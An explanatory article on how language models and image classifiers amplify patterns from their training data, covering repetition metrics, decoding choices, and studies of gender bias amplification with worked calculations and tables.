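# How language models amplify patterns in their training data

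## What it means for a model to exceed its training data

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers fit it to a large body of writing, called the training corpus, and the model can then generate new text. Some words, phrases and layouts appear more often in a model's output than in its training corpus, and this excess is called amplification. It ranges from overuse of stock words such as "delve" to sentences that repeat endlessly. For example, *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reported that small models repeated word pairs more than ten times as often as their training text.

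### How a model learns and writes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!". A model's vocabulary generally holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Given some text, called the context, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

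During training, a program runs the model over passages from the corpus and compares its predictions with the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the true token slightly more probable. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, summed over the corpus. A true token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The loss therefore heavily penalizes a model for neglecting continuations that occasionally occur.

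To generate text, a program takes the model's probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature setting sharpens the probabilities before the draw when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025).

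A base model is a model trained only to predict text. In post-training, developers train a base model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards.

### Why an excess needs a cause

In an invented corpus, "pepper" follows "salt and" 70 times in 100, and "vinegar" follows it the other 30. A model that gives "pepper" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss in the 70 cases but raises it much more in the other 30, so the average rises to 0.76. The average loss is lowest at exactly 0.7. A model with this minimum loss, sampled at random, produces "pepper" 70% of the time, just as the corpus does. This is called frequency matching, and a perfect learner would do it if its probabilities were sampled without changes.

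The same reasoning extends to patterns of any kind. Let *p* be the share of corpus texts that contain a pattern, and *q* the total probability that the model gives to texts containing it. Now multiply the probability of every such text by a number *s*, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. The average loss changes by

log(1 − *q* + *qs*) − *p* log *s*

and the slope of this expression at *s* = 1 is *q* − *p*. If the model overproduces the pattern, *q* is larger than *p*, and turning *s* down a little lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss has no such gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument for one particular set of texts, those to which the model gives more than a certain probability, but the algebra holds for any set.

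Training pushes against an excess, so it is unclear where one could come from. One possible answer is that the model cannot make the correction. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that base models answering questions should already have made any easy correction, but that a correction is easy only if the model encodes, before the first token of an answer, how likely each kind of answer is. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated: among questions where about 70% of a model's sampled replies agreed, the majority reply was right about 70% of the time. Base models that reasoned at length before answering were not reliably well calibrated. These results concern answers rather than phrases, so they support frequency matching only indirectly.

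*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) checks this more directly by estimating the temperature at which a given model best fits human text. The estimate should be 1 if the model's probabilities are right. For small and medium models, the estimates were all close to 1, at about 0.9 for code and 1.1 for jokes.

Real base models drift from the target over long outputs, though mostly towards too much variety. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the randomness of text generated at temperature 1 with the same models' loss on human text. The two are equal in a well-calibrated model, but in the models they tested, the generated text grew more random as it went on. They argue that this happens because a model has to leave some probability for a vast number of rare tokens, and once it samples one, the context becomes unfamiliar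 and its later predictions get worse. Larger models were hardly better calibrated on prose.

Plain sampling should therefore produce no excess repetition, and an older experiment supports this. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model, continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens, changing only the rule for picking tokens. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended on a phrase repeated at least three times. This was true of 0.28% of human continuations, 0.22% of those from plain sampling and 73.66% of those from greedy decoding.

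### Repetition within a text and across texts

A loop of this sort is repetition within a text, where the same words recur in one output. Repetition across texts occurs when a phrase or structure recurs in many separate outputs, as when a thousand stories all open with the same sentence. Each of those stories may contain no repeated phrases. A model could also loop in every text it writes, but on a different phrase each time, so that its texts show little overlap.

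The usual measure of repetition within a text is rep-n. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and a bigram is a run of two. Li and colleagues define the score as

rep-n = 1 − (number of unique n-grams ÷ number of all n-grams)

The sentence "the cat sat the cat ran" has five bigrams: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat the", "the cat" and "cat ran". Four are distinct, because "the cat" occurs twice, so rep-2 is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Repeating the whole sentence gives twelve words and eleven bigrams, only five of them distinct, and rep-2 rises to 0.55. If the text keeps repeating, rep-2 approaches 1.

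Researchers compute rep-n for a collection by scoring each text separately and averaging the results. The average doesn't measure repetition across texts, so a thousand copies of one story score the same as a single copy. Length also distorts the score, because a longer text has more chances to reuse a word pair. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows the effect of length on a related score, which adds up the share of unique n-grams for runs of one to four words and so has a maximum of 4. Human-written news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while human-written summaries averaging 52 words scored 3.16. Comparing rep-n between a model and its corpus therefore requires texts of equal length.

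Two other scores measure repetition across texts. The self-repetition score counts how many other outputs contain each four-word sequence in a given output. Self-BLEU uses a measure from machine translation to compare each output's wording with that of the others, and a higher value means the texts are more similar. In the GPT-2 experiment, Holtzman and colleagues also tried drawing only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Loops stayed rare, at 0.78% of texts, but Self-BLEU rose to 0.39, compared with 0.31 for human writing.

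Newer models show a similar split. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a standard compression program, which saves space by exploiting repeats, shrank human texts to 54% of their size and machine texts to 59%, so individual machine texts were, if anything, slightly less repetitive. Yet *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, found that a single model repeatedly gives similar responses to the same open-ended question, and that different models also give responses similar to each other's, sometimes using the same phrases. Low repetition within individual texts therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped overusing certain patterns.

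### Stating the size of an excess

The amplification factor is the rate of a pattern in a model's output divided by its rate in a comparison text. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) uses the same ratio, counting occurrences per 1,000 words. A factor of 1 means the rates match, above 1 means the model amplifies the pattern, and below 1 means the model underuses it.

Ideally the comparison text is the training corpus, but many developers do not publish theirs. Researchers often substitute other human writing, and the choice can change the factor considerably. Mahapatra points out that people mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and that explanatory documents contain more headings and lists than text in general. A model with perfectly correct probabilities would still show a factor above 1 for headings if the denominator came from the whole corpus, because frequency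 matching implies equal rates only in equal contexts.

Even with the right comparison text, the size of a change depends on the measure used. Suppose 60 of 100 human letters open with "I hope you are well" and 90 of 100 letters from a model do. The difference is 30 percentage points, and the ratio, which is the amplification factor, is 1.5. The odds are the share of letters with the phrase divided by the share without it, which is 60/40 = 1.5 for the human letters and 90/10 = 9 for the model's. The odds ratio is therefore 9/1.5 = 6.

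Each figure is correct but has limitations. The ratio is capped when the pattern is already common. Starting from 60%, it cannot go above 1.67, even if every letter opens with the phrase. It also depends on whether one counts the letters with the phrase or those without it. The share without it fell from 40% to 10%, a factor of 0.25, which looks like a bigger change than 1.5. The odds ratio treats the two sides alike, since it is 6 for letters with the phrase and one sixth for letters without it, but readers easily mistake it for "six times as often". It also requires a share of texts, so it cannot be used for a count per 1,000 words. The difference in points is easy to read, but it makes changes in rare patterns look negligible.

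For this reason, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) report both a difference and a ratio in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. They compared word use in biomedical abstracts with the level predicted from earlier years. "Delves" stood out by its ratio, at 28 times the expected frequency, and "potential" by its difference, at 4.5 percentage points above the expected frequency. A follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), found "these" in 50% of abstracts, where 33% was expected. The table compares the figures for "these" and two hypothetical cases from Kobak and colleagues with those for the invented letters.

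| Case | Comparison rate | Observed rate | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase in letters (invented) | 60% | 90% | 30 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Rare word (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Common word (hypothetical) | 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| "These" in abstracts | 33% | 50% | 17 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal for rare patterns but differ for common ones. For example, "these" and the opening phrase have the same ratio but very different odds ratios. The figures for abstracts understate how much models amplify patterns, because people wrote some of those abstracts without a model's help.

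### Where the excess can enter

Each of the several stages between the corpus and a finished output can change a pattern's rate by a different factor. Training can leave the base model's probabilities slightly off. The rule for choosing tokens can favour what is already probable. In the invented corpus, greedy decoding would write "pepper" every time, a factor of 1.43, and never "vinegar". The text so far also becomes context for later tokens, so a phrase that has appeared once can become more likely to appear again. If one measures the rate after each stage, the overall factor is the product of the separate ones. For example, if training multiplies a pattern's rate by 1.2 and the choice of tokens multiplies it by 5, the pattern ends up at 6 times its rate in the corpus.

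A model can repeat itself far more in a whole text than in single predictions. An early study, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), measured both in a base model. When the context was human text, the model's top-ranked next token was a word from the preceding 128 in 62% of cases, against 49% for the words people had actually written, a factor of about 1.3. When the same model wrote whole continuations by greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams were repeats, against 0.5% in human text, a factor of 86. The two factors do not measure quite the same thing, because single words recur far more readily than longer runs, but most of the excess repetition was not present in the individual predictions.

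Post-training optimizes for rewards and preference scores rather than for matching the frequencies in the corpus, so even a model that had learned those frequencies perfectly may stop matching them. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model's probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Developers also sometimes train new models on text that older models wrote. If an older model overused a pattern, a new model that matched its training data perfectly would still reproduce the excess.

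## Gender bias amplification, the source of the comparison

Li and colleagues compared the excess repetition in small language models with an older finding about photographs. An image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, can associate an activity with one gender more strongly than its training pictures do. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured this excess and called it bias amplification. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) credits them with first using the term.

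### Measuring the excess in photographs

Zhao and colleagues used two collections of photographs from the web. In imSitu, each picture is labeled with a verb for the activity and nouns for the people and things involved, so the labels for a picture of cooking might include a woman as the agent and a spatula as the tool. They removed verbs that mostly concern animals or things, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 pictures. The other collection, MS-COCO, has labels for the objects in each picture but not for gender, so they took gender from the captions and dropped any picture whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. They kept the 66 objects that appeared at least 100 times with a man or a woman.

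For both tasks they trained a model that scores combinations of labels rather than one label at a time. Such a model can correctly label a hard-to-see spatula because spatulas are common in cooking scenes, and it can label a hard-to-see cook "woman" because women are common in those scenes too.

The bias score of a verb or object *o* towards a gender *g* is

b(*o*, *g*) = c(*o*, *g*) ÷ [c(*o*, man) + c(*o*, woman)]

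where c counts the pictures that carry both labels. A score above 0.5 means that *o* leans towards *g*. Zhao and colleagues computed the score once from the training labels, written b\*, and once from the model's predictions for new pictures, written b̃. They assumed that the new pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures. The mean amplification is

(1/|*O*|) Σ [b̃(*o*, *g*) − b\*(*o*, *g*)], summed over all pairs with b\*(*o*, *g*) > 0.5

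where |*O*| is the number of verbs or objects. In other words, it is the average change in the share of whichever gender was already in the majority.

Mean bias amplification was 0.050, or 5 percentage points, for verbs and 0.036 for objects (0.032 in the paper's results table). The gender skew grew for 66% of objects but only 46% of verbs, so large increases in a minority of verbs produced the verb average. Amplification was greater where one gender had over 70% of the training pictures, with a mean of 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects.

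The best-known case is cooking. The cook was a woman in 66% of the cooking pictures used for training, and the model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of the cooking pictures it was given. That is a rise of 18 points, or an amplification factor of 84/66 = 1.27. The odds of the cook being labelled a woman rose from 66/34 = 1.94 to 84/16 = 5.25, an odds ratio of 2.7. The paper's abstract describes the same change as a disparity growing from 33% to 68%, which is the women's share minus the men's. The table adds two other verbs from the paper.

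| Verb and majority gender | Training share | Predicted share | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, women | 66% | 84% | 18 | 1.27 | 2.7 |
| Serving, women | 59.8% | 87.8% | 28 | 1.47 | 4.8 |
| Tuning, men | 87.8% | 100% | 12.2 | 1.14 | infinite |

"Tuning" has the smallest difference and ratio of the three, but its odds ratio is infinite because the model never labelled a woman as the agent.

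### Why a single answer exaggerates a majority

Suppose a picture of cooking shows only a pair of hands and a pan, and the correct probability that the cook is a woman is 0.66. The classifier has to give one answer. Always answering "woman" is right 66% of the time. Choosing "woman" at random with probability 0.66, and "man" otherwise, would be right only 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time. A classifier that picks the highest-scoring answer therefore labels every such cook a woman.

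If half of the cooking pictures show the cook's gender clearly and half do not, the predictions might be 66% women for the clear half and 100% for the unclear half. The overall share would then be 83%, almost the figure that Zhao and colleagues observed. This split is invented, but it shows that a large excess can arise even when every probability is correct. Greedy decoding has the same effect on a language model's choice of the next token.

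*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the excess comes from this forced choice. The study used the imSitu task again but added up the model's probabilities instead of its answers, so that a cook with a 0.7 probability of being a woman counted as 0.7 of a woman. The mean amplification was 0.032 in the probabilities and 0.097 in the answers. The figure for the answers is about twice what Zhao and colleagues had found on the same collection, so the absolute level should be treated with caution, but within this one experiment the forced choice tripled the excess.

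Jia and colleagues then looked for the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that would return each activity's gender share to its training value. This changed the amplification in the probabilities from 0.032 to −0.005, nearly eliminating it. The amplification in the answers fell from 0.097 to 0.067, so more than two thirds of it remained.

The excess of 0.032 is harder to explain, because training penalizes a model for giving the majority too much probability. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it becomes overconfident about new ones. They saw the probabilities become more extreme as the model overfitted, but did not test whether overfitting caused the amplification. This explanation is compatible with the argument for frequency matching, since a model can have a very low loss on its training pictures and still predict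 "woman" at the wrong rate for new ones.

### Correcting the answers

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy that leaves the trained model unchanged. Their corpus-level constraint requires that, across the whole set of new pictures, the share of men for each verb or object stay within 0.05 of its training value. A program first labels all the pictures and counts the genders. If women are too common among the cooks, it subtracts a penalty from the score for a woman cooking and labels everything again, adjusting the penalties for up to 100 rounds. The cooks whose scores for man and woman were nearly equal change label first, because a small penalty is enough to change the result.

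On the test pictures, the method reduced mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for verbs, a cut of 40.5%, and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, a cut of 47.5%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 24.14% to 24.01% for verbs and their participants, and the precision score for objects went from 45.40% to 45.38%. For cooking, women's share fell only from 84% to 80%. The method needs a batch of pictures, since a single picture has no gender share to correct.

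A much simpler correction worked better for objects. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released and found that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men when only 71.2% were. They raised the score a person needed to get the label "man" until the overall share was right. This reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. On average, then, the amplification for objects came from a general tendency to overpredict "man", not from stronger links between particular objects and genders.

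### The flaw in the original measure

An average near zero can hide errors in both directions, and Wang and Russakovsky showed that the original score sometimes gets the direction wrong. In MS-COCO, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men. Because this is above 50%, the score treats ovens as leaning towards men. But men make up about 71% of the people in the collection, so they appear with ovens less often than chance would predict. The model exaggerated this pattern, reducing men's share among people with ovens by 10 points. The original score counts that as −0.10, a reduction in bias, even though the link between women and ovens had grown stronger.

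The score also combines two errors. Among the pictures the model labelled with a keyboard, men's share was 83%, compared with 70% in the data. A man in the picture could have made the model more likely to report a keyboard, or a keyboard could have made it more likely to report a man. Wang and Russakovsky used the true labels to separate the two. In pictures that actually showed men, the model reported keyboards too rarely, at a rate of 0.0020 instead of 0.0032. In pictures that actually showed keyboards, it reported men too often, at 78% instead of 70%. The amplification therefore came from how the model assigned gender, not from how it recognized keyboards.

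Their directional measure keeps these errors apart. For a group *A* (such as men) and a task label *T* (such as "keyboard"), with a hat marking the model's predictions, it uses two differences:

- from group to task: P(*T̂* | *A*) − P(*T* | *A*)
- from task to group: P(*Â* | *T*) − P(*A* | *T*)

Each difference counts as amplification if it strengthens the association in the data. The association is positive if *A* and *T* occur together more often than they would by chance (P(*A*, *T*) > P(*A*)P(*T*)). This test accounts for men being more common overall. The measure is the average of the differences over all pairs, with the sign reversed for negatively associated pairs.

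To check the measure, Wang and Russakovsky masked out the people in the pictures. The original score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding gender made the object labels more biased. Under the directional measure, the influence of gender on object labels fell slightly, while the influence of objects on gender labels rose from 0.027 to 0.049. With the person hidden, the model had little besides the objects from which to guess gender.

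Researchers have continued to refine the measure. *DPA* (2024) points out that no earlier measure could show both the direction and the sign of amplification in a balanced dataset, where groups and labels start out unrelated. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies the directional idea to the automated scoring of English language learners. It traces amplification to wrongly high scores that go more often to other students and wrongly low scores that go more often to the learners.

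### When classifiers amplify

The photographs from the web could not show what causes amplification, because the strength of the bias and the difficulty of the task varied together. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues therefore created an artificial bias in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They randomly divided the classes of a standard image collection into "positive" and "negative" and then inverted some of the images. Inversion stood in for gender because it was easy to recognize and unrelated to what a picture showed, but could correlate with the right answer.

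In one setting, 20% of positive images and 80% of negative images were inverted, so 80% of the images left uninverted were positive. A model that classified images only by whether they were inverted would label all the uninverted images positive, 20 percentage points more than the actual share.

Hall and colleagues varied one condition at a time, usually training 20 models for each, and measured amplification with the directional score from group to task.

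- **Bias in the data.** The models did not amplify when the data had no bias. Between the extremes they did, and the excess generally grew with the bias until the bias was close to its maximum, where there was no room left.
- **Capacity.** Amplification was lowest at a middling model size and higher on either side. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can use it as extra evidence to become more confident.
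- **Amount of data.** Beyond a certain point, more training images reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little, probably because the models did not learn the bias at all.
- **Overconfidence.** The link was weak. Among larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among smaller ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.
- **Accuracy.** Early in training, accuracy was low and amplification high, and for most of the run one rose as the other fell. The two goals did not coincide exactly: the strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps parameters small) that gave the best accuracy was weaker than the one that gave the least amplification.

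Most of these results relate to how easily a model can recognize the group and the class. Hall and colleagues blended two pictures into one, with the first determining the class and the second the group, and varied which was more visible. The models dampened the bias when the group picture was hard to see and amplified it once that picture became the more visible of the two. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the roles so that the models had to predict inversion, and the models then dampened the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. A model seems to fall back on the group when the group is easier to recognize than the class, much as the imagined classifier falls back on "woman" when the cook is out of view.

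These experiments covered only image tasks with two possible answers, and they measured forced answers rather than probabilities. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) also found, by solving a simplified model mathematically, that amplification can occur even when two groups supply equal amounts of data.

### From labels to generated output

Image generators do not have to give the single most likely answer, but how they produce a picture can still affect its bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. They kept the trained models fixed and changed only the settings of this process, such as how much fresh noise is added along the way. Some settings amplified the bias in the data and others reduced it, so the amount of amplification depends on these settings as well as the trained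 model. They also warn that many reports of amplification compare a generator's output with real-world statistics rather than its training data, and that part of the amplification in one well-known case came from prompts less detailed than the training captions.

Wang and Russakovsky had run into the same problem with text. They gave FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, sentences about occupations and counted the pronouns it chose. For the same outputs, the amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 when compared with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 when compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 when compared with United States labour statistics. Only Wikipedia was part of the model's training data, and the margin of error on the Wikipedia figure was 0.031.

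In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of generated text with its training corpus. They studied OLMo 7B, a language model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. They then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million short texts about people in these occupations: the base model, one with further training on example instructions and answers (SFT), and one with additional training on pairs of better and worse answers (Instruct).

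The table shows how women's share changed from Dolma to each model's output, averaged over occupations. The last column shows the average distance from an even split, where 0.25 means a 75–25 split.

| Text | Change in women's share (points) | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | – | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B, base | −8.5 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | +10.5 | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | +27.1 | 0.25 |

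The base model amplified the male majority in its corpus, and later training reversed the shift. The Instruct model was exactly as far from an even split as Dolma, but mostly because it wrote about women too often instead of too rarely. The ranking of occupations by share of women partly stayed the same, with that share rising 52 points in the life and social sciences but only 10 in construction. The sampling settings made almost no difference, though Thaler and colleagues did not test greedy decoding.

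Some of these shifts may come from the method. The base model continued sentences such as "The [occupation] works", whereas the tuned models answered requests to describe a person, so the change from base to SFT combines the effects of training and the different prompt. The counting could also inflate a majority. Thaler and colleagues kept an output only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender, but they counted Dolma sentence by sentence. If each text had two independent mentions, each male with probability 0.7, then 49% of texts would be all male and 9% all female, so 84% of the texts kept would be male. Real texts usually describe one person, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it would push the base model's figure in the direction they observed.

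Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) repeated the exercise on a newer model, OLMo 3, in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction training, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to 76%, which is only about 1.5 times as high.

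The base model again had a different prompt from the others, which makes the first and largest step harder to interpret. The later versions shared a prompt, but the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last stages overlap widely, at 1.72 to 3.11 and 2.14 to 4.62. The steady rise from stage to stage is therefore less certain than the overall shift. The instruction data does not explain that shift, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most mentions of the chosen occupations were of men. Thaler and colleagues had similarly found that the instruction data for the older model was 61% male.

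Models can also learn an overall tendency without reproducing its details. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied speech translation systems that have to choose masculine or feminine forms. Their training data and output both leaned masculine, but none of the systems closely followed the data's gender rates for individual terms. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list as unsolved the basic question of what share of a profession's training pictures should show women for an image generator to produce a given share. They note that setting the two shares equal is not enough, and that each stage of a language model's training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias.

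### How far the comparison with repetition goes

Gender labels and repeated phrases share a mechanism. In both cases, a program that must choose the most likely option turns a moderate preference into a strong one, so a study of its answers alone will overstate how much its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the data.

Image classification differs from text generation mainly in that a photograph has a correct label. Wang and Russakovsky observe that a classifier that makes no errors doesn't amplify bias, so better recognition can eventually remove the excess. A sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, so always choosing the most likely word will overproduce common phrases no matter how good the model is. A language model's earlier words also affect its later ones, whereas a classifier's labels for one picture don't affect its labels for the next.

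The numbers are also not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues report differences in percentage points, and Li and colleagues report a ratio. For cooking, such a ratio could not have exceeded 1.52, whereas a phrase that goes from 1% of texts to 10% becomes ten times as common but gains only 9 points, half as many as cooking did.

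## The finding that models repeat themselves ten times as much as their data

A model that predicts text well can still write in loops. Li and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia articles. The prompt came from a passage on how to tell a general's grade, which went on to describe the buttons on generals' overcoats. The model instead wrote that "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict", twice in a row. The human passage also repeats itself, mentioning "two rows" of buttons for the senior generals and again for the brigadiers, but each repeat adds information. Li and colleagues tested whether models learn to loop from ordinary repetition of this kind.

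### Sorting the training text by repetition

They used five collections of text: Wikitext-103, which contains Wikipedia articles, and four parts of a public corpus called the Pile, which cover web pages (OpenWebText2), legal documents (FreeLaw), biomedical papers (PubMed) and scientific papers (ArXiv). They took the same number of words from each, roughly 100 million. For each collection, they then

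1. computed the rep-2 score of every training text and sorted the texts by it;
2. cut the sorted list into six shards with equal numbers of words, from the least to the most repetitive;
3. trained a new 12-layer GPT-2 model on each shard;
4. had all six models continue the same test texts by greedy decoding, and scored the continuations.

Within each collection, the models trained on more repetitive shards wrote more repetitive text. But models trained on text from different collections could differ in how much they repeated themselves, even when the text had the same rep-2 score.

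Longer texts, lists and formulaic prose score higher on rep-2, so the shards sorted by it probably differed in more than repetition. The training was also unlike that of current models. Each shard held about 17 million words, and the settings in the paper's appendix allow for 100,000 steps with 128 passages of up to 256 tokens each. A model could therefore have gone through its shard more than a hundred times, which makes overfitting likely.

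### The size of the factor

Li and colleagues say that models amplify the repetition in their data "by more than 10 times", but they don't show a calculation. The factors can be calculated from their main results, which come from models trained on three of the full collections. Each model continued a 32-token prompt for 128 tokens by greedy decoding.

| Collection | Human rep-2 | Model rep-2 | Factor | Human rep-4 | Model rep-4 | Factor |
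|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 3.56% | 47.05% | 13 | 0.28% | 32.64% | 117 |
| FreeLaw | 2.77% | 51.74% | 19 | 0.50% | 42.22% | 84 |
| OpenWebText2 | 4.53% | 73.96% | 16 | 0.61% | 67.91% | 111 |

The factor depends heavily on the length of the n-grams. A continuation of 128 tokens has 127 bigrams, so the Wikitext-103 scores correspond to about 60 repeated bigrams in the model's text and between four and five in the human text. For runs of four, they correspond to about 41 repeats and one third of a repeat. People often reuse pairs such as "of the" but seldom reuse four words in a row, whereas a model stuck in a loop repeats runs of every length. The human count therefore falls much faster than the model's as *n* grows. Li and colleagues also counted how many single words had already occurred among roughly the previous 16, and found 46.42% for the model and 10.64% for people,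 a factor of 4.4. The same continuations thus give factors from 4 to 117.

The average of 47%, and so the factor of 13, could also come from a model that gets stuck in a loop about half the time and otherwise writes normally, in which case few continuations would be close to 47% repeats. A text that cycles through the same ten tokens from the start has a rep-2 of 92%. In a hypothetical even split between such texts and ones that repeat as little as human text, the average would be 48%.

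### The human text in the denominator

The factor is only meaningful if the human texts were as long as the model's. Li and colleagues do not explain how they measured the human scores. An earlier paper that shares three authors with theirs, *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022), used the same Wikitext-103 test set, 32-token prompts and 128-token continuations. Its human scores for runs of two, three and four were 3.92%, 0.88% and 0.28%, compared with 3.56%, 0.84% and 0.28% in the later paper. The later human scores therefore very probably come from the original continuations of the prompts, or text of about that length.

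If so, the lengths match, and the comparison text is unseen writing from the same source as the training corpus, which makes it a reasonable stand-in. For a separate experiment, Li and colleagues drew 50,000 texts from Wikitext-103 and reported a rep-2 of 10.31%, nearly three times the figure in the human row. The texts in that sample were probably longer. Dividing the model's 47.05% by 10.31% would give a factor of only 4.6.

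### What greedy decoding contributes

All of these factors come from greedy decoding. Su and colleagues tested several decoding methods on the same GPT-2 model, which they had trained further on Wikitext-103. Greedy decoding gave a rep-2 of 69.21%, about 18 times the score for human text. Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold a set share of the probability (here 95%), gave 4.45%, or 1.1 times the score for human text. For runs of four, the factor was 1.5 under nucleus sampling and 222 under greedy decoding.

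The tenfold increase is compatible with frequency matching, since the same model, when sampled, repeated itself about as often as people do. The shards show that the amount of looping depends on the training text, but not that training alone multiplies repetition by ten.

Greedy decoding causes much more repetition in some tasks than in others. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, compared it with plain sampling. When a model wrote freely, the share of repeated n-grams was 73.3% with greedy decoding and 9.2% with sampling. When a model translated between English and German, the shares were 3.3% and 2.7%. A translation has to follow its source sentence and stop when that sentence is finished, which leaves little room for a loop.

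### Hiding repeated words during training

Li and colleagues also tested repetition without sorting the texts. Their method, repetition dropout, is used only during training and acts on attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. For each bigram that occurs more than once in a training passage, the method blocks attention to all of its occurrences with a probability of 0.6, choosing separately for each layer of the model. The passage stays the same, so the model still has to predict the repeated words, but it can rely less on their earlier appearances.

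Blocking any tokens at all might change how much a model repeats itself, so Li and colleagues also trained control models with the same number of blocked tokens, chosen at random. The table gives the rep-2 scores of the output, with perplexity in brackets.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Repetition dropout | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.05% (21.98) | 38.33% (23.50) | 9.78% (28.26) | 3.56% |
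| FreeLaw | 51.74% (16.13) | 38.82% (18.85) | 10.15% (20.68) | 2.77% |
| OpenWebText2 | 73.96% (80.37) | 63.43% (91.75) | 25.24% (107.02) | 4.53% |

On Wikitext-103, repetition dropout reduced the factor from 13 to 2.7, while the random version reduced it only to 10.8. The method also worked when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, reducing rep-2 from 54.26% to 11.36%.

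Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(true token))

where *N* is the number of tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 22 tokens at every step, always including the true one, would have a perplexity of 22. The rise from 21.98 to 28.26 means that the probability of the true token fell by 22% on average (as a geometric mean). Higher dropout rates reduced repetition further and raised perplexity further. The model pays this price because earlier words are useful evidence. A name that has come up once in an article is likely to come up again.

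To find out which repeats matter for prediction, Li and colleagues had people classify 300 repeated bigrams from Wikitext-103. Nearly half were grammatical, with words such as articles and conjunctions. About a quarter related to the subject of the text, such as "H. gammarus" in an article on that species, and another quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". They then blocked an ordinary GPT-2's attention to the earlier occurrence and measured the probability of the later one. The probability dropped noticeably for the subject words but hardly changed for the other two groups. The copying that a model learns from human text therefore seems mainly to help it keep track of the topic.

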